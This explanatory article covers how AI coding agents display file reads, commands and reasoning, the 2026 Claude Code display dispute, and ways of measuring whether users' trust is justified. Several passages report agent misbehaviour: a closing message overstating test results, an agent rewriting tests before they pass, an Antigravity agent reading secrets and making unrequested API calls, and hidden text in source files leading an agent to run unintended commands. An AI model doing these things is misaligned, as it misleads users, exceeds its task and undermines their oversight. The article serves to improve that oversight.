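# Showing users what an AI agent does: file reads, commands, reasoning traces and trust

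## What an agent can show, and when trust in it is justified

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by calling tools in a loop, with some independence from the person who set the task. It searches a codebase, opens and edits files, runs commands and tests, and ends with a message to the user. Such agents have quickly become common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which 59% did.

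One request can set off dozens of actions, and the company that makes the agent decides how much of this the user sees. It can show every file path and command, a running count, the model's reasoning, or only the finished code. The choice matters because the user has to decide whether to accept the work. More detail might help a developer notice a mistake, but it might also be clutter, or make the developer more confident without improving the work.

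### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes how Codex works, and Anthropic's documentation, chiefly *How Claude Code works*, does the same for Claude Code. The two coding agents have broadly similar designs. Each pairs a model, which can only generate text, with a surrounding program called the harness, which does everything else.

The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If the response contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and the exact values to pass to it, the harness runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model generates a message without a tool call, and control then returns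 to the user. Bolin calls everything from the request to the closing message one "turn", and notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls in that time. Anthropic's developer documentation uses "turn" for a single round trip. Many models also generate a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before an answer or an action.

Bolin prints the three items that Codex keeps from one round trip. The reasoning item holds a short summary in plain text and the rest of the reasoning in encrypted form, which OpenAI decrypts on its own servers. The tool call item holds the tool's name, an identifier and the exact arguments, which in his example are the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. The output item holds the same identifier and the text that the command printed. A session's calls and outputs, listed in order, form an action log.

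Claude Code saves a similar log on the user's own disk, writing each message, tool use and result to a plain-text file. People can use the agent from a terminal, a desktop app, a code editor or Slack. According to Anthropic, the interface changes how they see the agent, but the loop underneath stays the same. Designers can therefore decide separately what to record and what to display, for example by hiding a file path on the screen but keeping it in the log.

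Organisations can also export events from Claude Code to their own monitoring systems, but these records are less detailed. Anthropic's *Monitoring* lists what the export contains for each completed tool call: the tool's name, an identifier, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, the size of its input and result, the category of any error, and where the permission to run it came from. By default, the export leaves out commands and other arguments, so an administrator can see that the agent ran a shell command for four seconds but not which command it ran. Administrators can switch on a setting to include the arguments, but the export still cuts individual values at 512 characters.

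### One bug fix at four levels of display

A second Anthropic page, *How the agent loop works*, follows a short task from start to finish. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its test file, makes an edit, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. The version below keeps this outline and adds invented details, including a third file and a narrower second test run. The invented bug is that the login code compares a token's expiry time in seconds with the current time in milliseconds, so every token looks expired.

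**A final diff only.** A diff lists the lines that a change removes and adds.

```
src/auth.ts
-  return token.exp < Date.now();
+  return token.exp * 1000 < Date.now();
```

This is enough to judge the edit, and for a one-line fix a competent developer may want nothing more. But some actions don't change the code. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a command that deletes data and a file read that exposes secrets, and therefore treat reviewing an agent's code and approving its actions as separate checks. A developer can do one carefully and neglect the other.

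**Counts of actions.**

```
Searched for 1 pattern, read 3 files
Edited 1 file, ran 2 commands
```

A condensed view shows the user that the agent explored before it edited, and roughly how much, but not which files it opened. Anthropic made this kind of view the default in Claude Code and moved the full file paths to a verbose mode, as its engineer Boris Cherny explained on Hacker News (username bcherny).

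**The same calls with paths, patterns and commands.**

```
Bash   npm test                     3 failed, 41 passed
Grep   "token.exp" in src/          5 matches in 3 files
Read   src/auth.ts
Read   src/auth.test.ts
Read   .env
Edit   src/auth.ts                  1 line changed
Bash   npm test -- auth.test.ts     12 passed
```

The seven lines of output show several things that the counts leave out. The agent opened `.env`, a file where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. Its search found the expiry field in three source files, but it read only two files under `src/`, so it left at least one file containing the field unread. The second test run, after the edit, covered only one test file, so the 12 tests that passed were only part of a suite of 44. These details don't prove that the fix is bad, but they give a developer who knows the project specific things to check. A developer unfamiliar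 with the project will see only routine output.

**Those calls with reasoning text.** Just before the agent opens `.env`, this display adds:

```
exp is in seconds and Date.now() is in milliseconds, so every token
looks expired. Check .env for a custom token lifetime before editing.
```

Depending on the product, the user sees either the model's raw reasoning trace or a shorter summary, usually written by another model. This text can explain why the agent made a call, which a list of calls can't. It can explain a bug in two lines, so the user can object to a wrong diagnosis before the agent makes an edit. It can also give a harmless reason for opening a file of secrets, and a user who had paused over that action may then move on. The text is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's output.

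Programmers who build their own agents on Anthropic's software make the same choice in code. Anthropic says they can handle only the final result or handle a message for every round trip, including its tool calls. A separate setting controls whether they receive the reasoning text.

### Recorded and narrated actions

Anthropic's example ends with the message "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The model generated that message, but anyone can confirm that it is true from the test output, which the harness also holds. If the agent in the altered version ends with "all tests pass now", it overstates the result, because the log contains a run of 12 tests after the edit and no run of the other 32. A user who sees only the diff and the closing message can't tell the accurate claim from the overstated one.

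The harness creates a log entry by running a call and storing the result, so the entry's accuracy does not depend on the model's honesty or competence. The model writes the closing messages, progress notes, plans and reasoning traces, which can be false because it misrepresents what it did or because it makes a mistake.

Two ordinary features, compaction and delegation, make plain mistakes more likely in an agent's closing message, because the model may have only a shortened record of the events it describes. When a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Agents can also delegate part of a job to a subagent, a second instance with its own context. The subagent's tool calls never enter the main model's context,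 and the main model receives only a summary.

A single log entry can contain both a record of what the agent did and the model's narration of it. The parameters that Anthropic lists for shell commands include the command and a description. The model writes both, but the harness executes only the command. An interface that displays "Run the test suite" when the command was `npm test -- auth.test.ts` is showing narration, even though the text comes from the log.

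The record also has limits. It shows that the harness ran a command and received a certain output, but not necessarily what the program did while running. For example, a test script can open files or contact a server without another tool call. A passing test means little if the agent rewrote the test beforehand, although the log will at least contain the edit.

### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

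The terms for describing users' trust in agents come from research on people who supervise machines, such as pilots and plant operators. The standard reference is Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Later work repeats this definition, including *The Development of Overtrust*, a study of how people interact with robots. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the machine's output, such as accepting, checking or discarding it. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely. A developer who has ten minutes to review a large change from an agent is in this situation.

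Lee and See distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation when they should not, from disuse, in which they reject automation that would have helped them. The remedy is calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See also cautioned that reliance comes in degrees. This applies to coding agents too, since a developer may keep half of a change, or accept all of it and run extra tests.

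Trust calibration is hard to measure from users' reports alone. Measuring it requires independent evidence of how well the system performs, as *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out. That study had no such evidence and asked people to judge for themselves whether their trust was well placed. A survey in which developers report that a display makes them trust an agent more has the same limitation, because it doesn't establish whether the agent deserved that trust.

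Knowing how often an agent is right does not help a user decide which of its results to accept. Suppose an agent is right four times in five and the user believes exactly that. The user's trust matches the agent's overall accuracy, but if the user accepts 80 out of 100 results at random, about 64 of those will be right and 16 wrong. A display adds to what the user learns from the average only if it helps them tell one result from another. Trust is justified, in the sense needed here, when it is higher for right results than for wrong ones.

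Two quantities capture this. The first is discrimination:

*discrimination = (right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs) − (wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs)*

The share of right outputs a user accepts, minus the share of wrong outputs they accept, is zero for a user who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by tossing a coin. It is 100 percentage points for a user who accepts all the right outputs and none of the wrong ones.

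The other quantity is false trust, which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user has judged it correct:

*false trust = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all outputs accepted*

The study's participants judged answers to difficult exam questions. With a coding agent, accepting a change counts here as judging it correct. This is a simplification, because people sometimes accept work they have doubts about.

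False trust is easier to understand than discrimination, but also easier to misread. A user who accepts only one output in a hundred, and happens to pick a right one, has a false trust of zero but has rejected a lot of good work. Palod and colleagues make a similar point about a user who marks every answer as wrong, so they also report how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Discrimination is the difference between those two rates.

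False trust also depends heavily on how good the system is. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *r* for the share of right outputs that the user accepts and *w* for the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. Then

*false trust = (1 − p)w ÷ [pr + (1 − p)w]*

If a user accepts 87.5% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, false trust (the share of accepted outputs that are wrong) is 40.7% when half the outputs are wrong, 14.6% when a fifth are wrong, and 3.5% when one in twenty is wrong. False trust falls only because the agent improves, since the user is equally careful in each case. Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their study wrong because, if nearly every answer were right, people who accepted everything would do well and every form of explanation would look fine. Their false-trust percentages therefore do not apply to an agent that is right most of the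 time.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An agent completes 100 tasks, 80 of them correctly. A user decides which results to accept under three conditions: with no display of the agent's work, with Display A, and with Display B.

| | No display | Display A | Display B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right results accepted (of 80) | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| Wrong results accepted (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 5 |
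| Discrimination (points) | 27.5 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
| False trust | 14.6% | 18.8% | 6.3% |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 | 89 |

With no display, the user accepts 70 of 80 right results (87.5%) and 12 of 20 wrong ones (60%), so discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 27.5 points. False trust, the share of accepted results that are wrong, is 12 of 82, or 14.6%. With Display A, the user accepts nearly everything, including 97.5% of right results and 90% of wrong ones, so discrimination falls to 7.5 points and false trust rises to 18.8%. With Display B, the user accepts 92.5% of right results and 25% of wrong ones, which raises discrimination to 67.5 points and reduces false trust to 6.3%.

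Both displays raise the acceptance of right results, but only B makes trust better justified, and several measures that a company might use would not show this. Total acceptances rise from 82 to 96 under A and fall to 79 under B, so a team that counts accepted changes would ship A. Correct decisions also rise slightly under A, from 78 to 80, because most of the agent's work is good and accepting all of it unread would also score 80. A real comparison would also need the time users spend, which the table leaves out. B could be not worth using if each extra error caught took an hour of reading.

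People who study and build coding agents disagree about whether watching an agent's file reads, commands and reasoning helps people catch errors, whether reasoning text makes trust more accurate, and whether that text accurately describes how the model reached its output. They also disagree about how useful logs are for debugging, whether developers look at what is on the screen, and whether hiding it makes them anxious.

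## Every action on screen, or a summary with details on demand

Early in 2026 Anthropic shortened what Claude Code prints while the agent reads and searches files, and many developers objected. One view in the argument that followed was that developers should see the name of each file and the text of each command as the agent works. The other was that the screen should show a summary, with details available to anyone who wants to open them.

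### What changed in Claude Code

Claude Code used to list each file that the agent read. Sawers (2026), in *Claude Code hid file-access data*, reproduces an example in which `package.json`, `tsconfig.json` and `README.md` each have their own line, with the number of lines read. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released on 27 January 2026, replaced these lists with a count, such as "Read 3 files (ctrl+o to expand)".

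Developers could not have learned of this from the release notes. In the changelog entry for 2.1.20, Anthropic (2026) says only that "collapsed read/search groups" would use the present tense while the agent was working and the past tense afterwards.

Users soon complained on GitHub. One complaint, issue 21151, had 184 reactions by the time someone documented an unofficial patch that restores the file names (*Show File in Collapsed Read*). Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked developers on GitHub to try the new display for a few days and said that Anthropic's own developers liked the reduced noise. Users could restore the names through verbose mode, but that mode also printed much that they didn't want. Cherny's team therefore cut verbose mode down to file paths and search patterns, and moved the model's full reasoning and the output of hooks (scripts that users attach to the agent's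 actions) behind the ctrl+o shortcut.

*Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, a blog post by a developer who goes by Yoshi, appeared on Hacker News on 11 February. Cherny replied less than four hours later. He wrote that his team had used the new display internally for over a month and that most users preferred it, but that it had "missed the mark for a subset". He also promised to reduce the subagent output that still cluttered verbose mode. The Register covered the dispute on 16 February under the headline *Anthropic tries to hide Claude's AI actions. Devs hate it*. That article, posted to Hacker News the same day, set off another long discussion.

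Reusing the name "verbose mode" caused some of the trouble. Several people who replied to Cherny rejected the revised mode because they remembered how much output the old one produced, and one complained that his logging scripts depended on the old behaviour. Cherny conceded that his team probably should have renamed it.

Anthropic then compromised by adding some detail to the default view. From version 2.1.45, released on 17 February, Claude Code shows the current file name or search pattern beneath the summary line until the group of reads is finished.

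| View | File reads and searches | Reasoning, hook output and subagent output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default, while the agent is reading | A count, plus the current file or pattern | Hidden |
| Default, afterwards | A count only | Hidden |
| Verbose mode | Every path and pattern | Hidden |
| Full transcript (ctrl+o) | Every path and pattern | Shown |

The rows for verbose mode and the transcript are based on Cherny's description. No release up to 10 March reversed the new default, and none of the additions and changes that Anthropic (2026) lists for 30 October to 10 November 2026 affects it. The default is probably still the one in the table.

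Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, treated missing file names as a possible fault, whereas Anthropic had removed them on purpose. In a forum thread titled *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user who had lost the names said he was going back to version 2.2. Cursor replied that a plug-in making many tool calls might be affecting the display, and asked him to turn such plug-ins off to help find the cause. Showing an agent's actions is also easier for Cursor, because a chat panel in a graphical editor has more room and more ways to fold text than a terminal.

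### Reasons to show each file and command

Most of the people who objected were not asking to see everything. One told Cherny that he wanted only the file paths, not verbose mode or the files' contents. Another did not consider a list of file names verbose. They objected to the file count because it takes up a line of the screen without showing which files the agent accessed.

These developers mainly used the file names to stop the agent early. A chief technology officer who posts as btown explained that in a large codebase, files containing the word "payment" or "onboarding" may belong to different parts of the business. He saw an agent go into the wrong part at least once a day, usually because he had written his prompt in a hurry. He wanted to see within the first three seconds what the agent was reading, and once he knew it was in the right place, he would move on to another task. Another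 developer watched for times when the agent had lost a fact during compaction and was searching a whole directory tree for it. He would then press Escape, though he would have preferred the agent to ask him for the fact.

Interrupting the agent early also saves tokens, the units of text companies use to meter model use. A developer who replied to Cherny said that seeing the file names had often let him step in with a little more context, "saving thousands of tokens". Each file the agent reads also takes up some of the limited amount of text the model can consider at once, so reading the wrong files can hamper the rest of the session as well as add to the bill.

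This argument works only if someone is watching at the right moment and knows the codebase well enough to see that a path is wrong. The path also has to be a good sign of trouble, which it isn't always. An agent may open an irrelevant file, discard it and carry on correctly, in which case the interruption takes more time than it saves.

The time a developer spends watching an agent depends heavily on which part of each task they watch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gives an agent 20 tasks a day, that each takes ten minutes, and that one of them starts in the wrong place. Watching the first five seconds of every task takes 100 seconds a day and can save nearly ten minutes of wasted work. Watching every task from start to finish takes 200 minutes and, for this kind of mistake, saves no more. Btown's request is reasonable partly because it requires so little attention. It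 supports showing file names at the start of a task much more than it supports a running record that someone must follow for an hour.

Access to sensitive files is different. In the bug fix described earlier, the list of calls showed that the agent had opened `.env`, but the count did not. A commenter in the discussion that beardyw started argued that anyone who lets an AI touch their files needs to know exactly which ones, to check that it is doing what they meant. But displaying a read doesn't prevent it, because the model usually has the contents before a person could react to the path. A developer who notices can still stop the agent before its next action or replace the exposed key. To notice, they have to watch throughout, since the agent may open the file at any point, and spot one line among perhaps hundreds.

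A developer can audit a session afterwards without a live display, provided that the harness keeps a log. Claude Code kept its logs throughout the dispute, and one developer used them to build claude-devtools, an open-source program that Sawers describes. It reads the session files on the user's disk and reconstructs the reads, searches, edits and tool calls. It also shows how many tokens were used for files, tool output and reasoning, and separates the work of subagents, which is hard to follow in the terminal. Its author wanted more detail than the default view gives but less than verbose mode. The tool weakens the claim that Anthropic had made sessions impossible to inspect, but a developer who only wants to scroll back and see what happened an hour ago now needs an extra program or mode.

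Some developers also used the paths to keep up their own knowledge of the code. One, replying to Boris Cherny, said that file paths had helped him understand both the work and what the agent had learned about it, and compared the new display to running down a foggy street. Paths could plausibly help people who will have to maintain the code later, because a path such as `billing/refunds/rules.ts` reminds them that the module exists and that the current task depends on it. But they have to read the paths as they go by and know roughly what the files contain, and the only evidence in these discussions is users' own accounts. A developer might learn more from reading the diff carefully or opening two of the files.

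The most unusual objection came from a screen-reader user who is chief technology officer of an accessibility company. Sighted users can skim a list of paths and skip what doesn't matter, but a screen reader speaks the lines in order. "Read 3 files" gave this user no information, and the original verbose mode made the screen reader speak subagent transcripts, reasoning and file contents. The old list of paths and patterns had provided a usable amount of detail. Cherny recommended the reworked verbose mode, which removes most of the extra speech, but the user still wanted to know whether the screen reader would speak exactly the old text.

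All of these arguments except the one about auditing depend on somebody watching the agent work. Cherny later explained that Claude Code hides the model's reasoning "since most people don't look at it". If the same is true of file paths, showing every path helps the minority who look and adds clutter for everyone else.

### Reasons to show a summary

Cherny's main argument is that agents now do far more between user messages. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, he wrote, the model could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. A list that filled a quarter of the screen in the early version would now scroll for pages, and users had told Anthropic that the output overwhelmed them.

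Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code at Anthropic, told the programmer Simon Willison in an interview that early on she had to monitor everything the agent tried to do. She read each permission prompt carefully and often refused, asking whether the agent had checked a particular file. Her account supports Cherny's point that early users had to supervise closely. It also shows that they were largely supervising the agent's choice of files, so a developer who still works that way will miss the file names more than anything else in the display.

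Cherny adds that the agent's work becomes more correct on average as models improve, so each line of the record is less likely to reveal a problem. Even so, a longer session may contain as many mistakes as before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older agent takes 30 actions per session and gets one in ten wrong, while a newer one takes 300 and gets one in a hundred wrong. Both make three mistakes per session, but someone watching the newer agent has to read ten times as many lines to find them. Real error rates may have fallen faster than sessions have lengthened. If they haven't, longer sessions can make line-by-line watching a poor use of time even though there are as many mistakes to find, and a developer who stops watching needs another way to find them.

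Cherny said on GitHub that he thought users' attention should go instead to diffs and to the output of commands and outside tools. A file read changes nothing on the user's machine, whereas an edit or a command can break something. Someone with a few minutes to spare will usually do better to read the 40 lines the agent changed than the names of 40 files it looked at. This argument assumes that people will read the diffs when the file paths disappear, but they might look at another window instead. It also leaves out the two cases that critics cared about most: the agent opening a file of secrets, which matters even if nothing changes, and the agent choosing the wrong files, which tends to produce a wrong diff later.

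A commenter in the discussion of The Register's report thought Anthropic was designing for a different way of working, in which teams of agents run for long stretches and nobody watches. He thought the change made sense for that way of working, but did not believe the agents were reliable enough yet. Cherny's position is closer to this than the tone of the dispute might suggest. He expected Anthropic could hide more as models improve and users come to trust them, but said it was too early to hide everything.

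Anthropic also has to serve very different users. Cherny's team first built the tool for themselves, but many engineers now depend on it, in terminals with little space, a single font size and uneven support for colour. Some terminals also draw text slowly, he said, which makes long output stutter. Other commenters replied that terminals have handled large amounts of text for decades, and that the slowness came from the way Anthropic had built its interface. Cherny said his team had recently rewritten that part of the program to make it much more efficient, so slow drawing is at best a temporary reason to show less, and a weak one for leaving out three short file names.

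The unofficial patch prints "Read 3 files" followed by the three paths in brackets on the same line. If the agent has read more than three files, the patch prints the last path and the number of others. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, Claude Code had already collected the names but discarded them when it collapsed the line. For short groups of reads, then, Anthropic could have kept most of what its critics wanted without using an extra line. A bare count is easier to justify when an agent reads 50 files, because the paths won't fit on one line.

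Several people asked Cherny whether the count was any use by itself. One suggested that Claude Code might as well show a spinner. Another asked for a single situation in which he could tell from the number of files whether the agent was on the right track. The count can help at the extremes, since an agent that edits a module without reading any file, or reads 60 files to correct a spelling mistake, has probably gone wrong. Otherwise it shows little more than that the agent is busy.

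Anthropic's evidence that most users preferred the summary is also weak. Cherny gave no figures, and the people who used it internally for a month know the product unusually well and can easily find the setting that brings the names back. Even a well-run survey would show only what users like, not whether they accept fewer wrong results.

Cherny's last argument is that nobody has lost any information. The interface shows the most relevant facts first and lets users open the rest, which designers call progressive disclosure. A developer can press ctrl+o once, or turn on verbose mode permanently in the settings. Both take few keystrokes, so a user who already suspects something can easily check.

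### Whether a hidden detail can alert anyone

Users often need to see the details of an action before they can suspect a problem. The line "Read 3 files" looks the same whether the third file is a test or a list of passwords. Pressing ctrl+o would reveal the difference, but nothing on the screen gives the user a reason to press it. Details on demand can't alert users to a problem, though they can confirm a suspicion or help explain a failure afterwards.

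Verbose mode partly settles the disagreement, because a user who leaves it on sees every path without asking. The remaining disagreement is over which setting should be the default, which matters because people can't switch on a mode they have never heard of. One user told Cherny he had thought he was going crazy when the file names vanished, and suggested that Claude Code print a line for a few days explaining how to get them back. The "(ctrl+o to expand)" label gives part of that explanation, but it points to the full transcript rather than to the mode that shows only paths.

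Software can also alert users automatically, without anyone having to watch. Claude Code lets users write rules that deny particular tool calls or make the agent ask first. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic added two narrower checks. One is a prompt that appears before a web or shell call sends the user's account email address over the network. The other is an optional setting that makes the agent's file-editing tools refuse any path outside the working folders.

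For secrets, a rule like this is better than a list of paths because it can stop the read before it happens and doesn't depend on the user staying alert through 200 actions. Both can miss a file that a script opens while running.

When a check stops the agent to ask for approval, the user needs the detail that the summary leaves out. Anthropic learned this from a fault in its own permission prompts. If the agent tried to move to an outside folder and run a command there, the prompt could offer only to allow reading from that folder, without showing the command. Anthropic added the command to the prompt on 5 March 2026. Since 30 October, Claude Code has also prevented users from approving a previously blocked call that they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short. Anthropic has added this detail to approvals while reducing what it shows users who are only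 watching the agent work.

Rules only help with dangers somebody has foreseen and can describe. A developer can forbid the agent to open `.env`, but can't usefully forbid it to read the wrong payment module, because that module may be the right one for another task. Only a person who knows what they meant by "payment" can spot that mistake from a path, and they need to see the path without asking for it. The line Anthropic added on 17 February partly meets this need by showing each file's name as the agent reads it, but a developer who looks too late will see only the count.

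## Results to check instead of steps to watch

Cherny wanted Claude Code's users to look at diffs and command output rather than lists of file reads. Google and OpenAI had already built products that took this idea further. Their agents give users something to check, such as a plan, a test result or a screenshot, and the products make the stream of actions less prominent.

### Google's artefacts and OpenAI's citations

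Google launched Antigravity, a code editor designed around agents, in November 2025. Google (2025) argued that handing work to an agent requires trust but that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Antigravity's agents therefore produce artefacts for users to check instead of logs, such as task lists, implementation plans, screenshots and browser recordings. Users can comment on an artefact as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comments into account without stopping work.

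According to VentureBeat, Google's Antigravity team thought that neither full transparency nor the finished code alone builds trust, and promised a "necessary and sufficient set of artifacts and verification results". "Sufficient" implies that a user who checks the artefacts needs nothing else, which is a strong claim.

Kevin Hou, who leads product engineering for Antigravity, explained in a conference talk why it produces artefacts. According to AI Engineer's *Defying Gravity*, agents' tasks had become too long and complex for users to read every message, and splitting the conversation into chunks still left them scrolling to find out what had happened. The agent decides whether an artefact is useful and what form it should take. It may not need one to change a title, but for a larger task it can start with a plan that lists open questions and end with a "walkthrough", in which it explains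 what changed and gives evidence that the change works. Users can still read the full conversation.

OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service in May 2025, when a task typically took between one and 30 minutes. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI promised "verifiable evidence" of the agent's actions through citations of terminal logs and test outputs. The post also includes the model's standing instructions, which require it to cite line numbers from files or saved terminal output in its closing message. OpenAI still considered it essential for users to review all the code themselves.

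A citation links a claim in the model's output to the harness's record. In the earlier bug fix, a citation on the claim "all tests pass now" would lead to the line "12 passed", and a user who knew the size of the suite would notice that it has more than 12 tests. But the model also chooses the citations, so it can cite an irrelevant line or leave a weak claim uncited.

Both products have since changed. Google redesigned Antigravity in May 2026 and split it into two applications, as Gergely (2026) reported in *The Pulse*. In its current guide, Google says that artefacts "solve the trust gap", but also that the agent only "might" create them. Users can type `/plan` to get a plan before the work starts, which they review unless they have set the agent to proceed without review. The agent decides whether to add a task list, screenshots or a walkthrough.

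Some users found the agent harder to supervise in the new design. The forum post *From IDE to Black Box* complains that commands, file changes and reasoning had become difficult to follow, and asks for clearer diffs and a more visible terminal. In another thread, *Learn from VSCode, Antigravity UI is lacking*, a user says that the terminal view disappears after each task finishes, and suggests keeping it for audits, as with artefacts.

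Codex still supplied logs, test results and citations with each task in September 2025, according to VentureBeat. For the newer desktop app, OpenAI's *Codex app features* describes a sidebar with the agent's plan, sources, generated files and summary. It also describes a diff pane and a terminal where users can run their own checks, but it does not list log citations. According to OpenAI's *Review*, the diff pane takes its contents from Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, so it includes the user's own uncommitted edits as well as the agent's. Users can comment on a line, or accept or revert anything from a single block of changes to the whole diff.

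### When a result is worth showing

A result helps a user only if checking it takes less time than redoing the task and the result would probably look different if the run had gone wrong. Almost all results meet the first condition, because reading them is quicker than repeating the task. They vary much more in how well they meet the second.

Write *a* for the probability that a result looks fine when the work is right, and *b* for the probability that it looks fine when the work is wrong. Then, for a result that looks fine,

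*odds that the work is right = odds before looking × (a ÷ b)*

If *a* and *b* are equal, the user learns nothing from looking at the result. The table applies this, using invented probabilities, to an agent that gets 80 of 100 tasks right and a user who accepts all work whose evidence looks fine.

| Evidence | Looks fine if right (*a*) | Looks fine if wrong (*b*) | Wrong results caught (of 20) | Discrimination (points) | False trust |
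| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test suite | 95% | 20% | 16 | 75 | 5.0% |
| Screenshot | 98% | 60% | 8 | 38 | 13.3% |
| Model's summary | 99% | 95% | 1 | 4 | 19.3% |

A user who accepted everything unread would have a false trust of 20%, so reading the summaries barely helps. If each check takes a minute, a user spends about six minutes for every wrong result caught with the test results, and 100 minutes with the summaries. The test suite also fails four pieces of good work, which someone then has to investigate.

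A real test suite's usefulness depends on what it covers. If the suite passed before the agent's edit and still passes afterwards, the edit probably broke nothing the tests cover, but this doesn't show that it fixed anything. A test that failed before the edit and passes afterwards is much better evidence of a fix. In the login example, three tests failed at first, so the user should check that those three now pass.

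A screenshot works well for a missing button or a broken layout, because the user can see the fault in seconds. It works badly for the login bug, because the login form looks the same whether or not the code compares times correctly. A recording of someone logging in would be better, because the buggy version would reject the login. Hou demonstrated a recording in which the agent clicked through a feature it had just added to a web page. AI Engineer cautions that such a recording is evidence of those interactions and doesn't guarantee that the rest of the application works.

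Summaries are the least useful results to check because a model that has failed without detecting it will write much the same summary as one that has succeeded. They improve when they contain claims that the user can check. A summary with only "Fixed the login bug" is less useful than one that also includes "I assumed that `exp` is in seconds", which a developer may know to be false.

Plans are useful for the same reason, and users can read them before the agent edits anything. If a plan named the wrong payment module, btown, the developer who worried about agents going into the wrong part of a large codebase, could notice without watching file names go by. But reading a good plan would not reveal a mistake the agent made later while carrying it out.

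### Showing where a change fits

A diff doesn't show how the changed lines relate to the rest of the program. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a display designed to show this. It draws the project as a graph of about eight modules, each representing something the software does, with labelled arrows between them. A module blinks while the agent reads or edits its files, and changed modules stay highlighted until the user's next request.

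Such a graph meets the second condition only for some mistakes. If the agent edits the wrong payment module, the wrong box lights up, but a bad edit to the right module looks the same as a good one.

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned 16 developers to use a chat panel with or without the graph. Everyone used the same coding agent to make three changes to a version of Python-Markdown, an open-source project, with each change building on the last. They had 15 minutes per change and then took a test of how well they understood the project, with the interface still open for reference.

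| Median | Graph and chat | Chat only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding of the features built (of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Time on task 1 (minutes) | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| Time on task 2 (minutes) | 10.3 | 14.5 |
| Time on task 3 (minutes) | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The graph made almost no difference to overall understanding, although it may have changed what people understood. Each group earned 44 points on the features they had built. The graph group earned 37 of these for explaining how components relate and 7 for locating code, while the other group earned 27 and 17. With eight people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The answers were scored by a model, Claude Opus 5, and not by any independent human.

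The groups differed most clearly in pace. The chat-only group took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while the graph group took 0.4 minutes longer. Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they treat it as a result to test again.

All 48 attempts passed their tests, so the study can't show whether the graph helps people reject bad work, and the graph group's slightly lower trust is hard to interpret. One participant still asked for diffs, and another wanted to write tests that the agent couldn't see. All eight people in the graph group admitted to accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

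### Harms that leave the result unchanged

Users can't tell from the result whether an agent read a password file before correctly fixing a bug, because the diff, test output and screenshot look the same either way.

In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls* (2026), a user reported asking Antigravity for a small repair to garbled text and button labels in a Telegram bot. According to the report, the agent read the local `.env` file, printed the bot's secret tokens in the terminal and used them to contact Telegram. It also created unrelated scripts. A diff could have revealed the scripts but not the file read. The user had set Antigravity to accept every action. The report is weak evidence because someone who replied on the forum could not reproduce the behaviour, and another person pointed out that the stated date was about a week in the future.

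The general risk is better supported. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that PromptArmor researchers found that, under certain default settings, text hidden in source files could make the agent run commands the user never intended.

People who prefer checking results to watching steps can answer this objection by limiting what the agent can do, as Claude Code's rules against particular tool calls do. When OpenAI launched Codex, each task ran in an isolated container with no internet access, so an agent that read a secret had no direct way to send it elsewhere. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, which made the agent more useful but weakened this protection.

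The harness could also report side effects as a result to check, in a short list of the sensitive files the agent opened and the servers it contacted. Users could read the list in seconds, and it would include `.env` if the agent had opened that file. The list would need to come from the harness, not the model, and like the action log it could miss files that a script opens.

### Evidence that the agent makes for itself

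Agents often write the tests for their own code, so the same mistake can appear in both. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that tokens store their expiry time in milliseconds. It may write login code on that assumption and a test that uses a token in milliseconds. The test passes, but real users still can't log in. If 80% of wrong results in the earlier table passed instead of 20%, false trust would rise from 5% to 17.4%, while the screen would still show "passed".

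Tests that existed before the task are therefore preferable, because they don't share the agent's misunderstanding, provided the agent hasn't edited them. Tests the agent can't see, which the Vibe-GUIDE participant wanted, also prevent it from fitting the code to the test. If the agent has to write the tests, the user can read those first. A test that creates a token and checks whether a login succeeds may be only a few lines long, and it shows the assumption about milliseconds more plainly than the code does.

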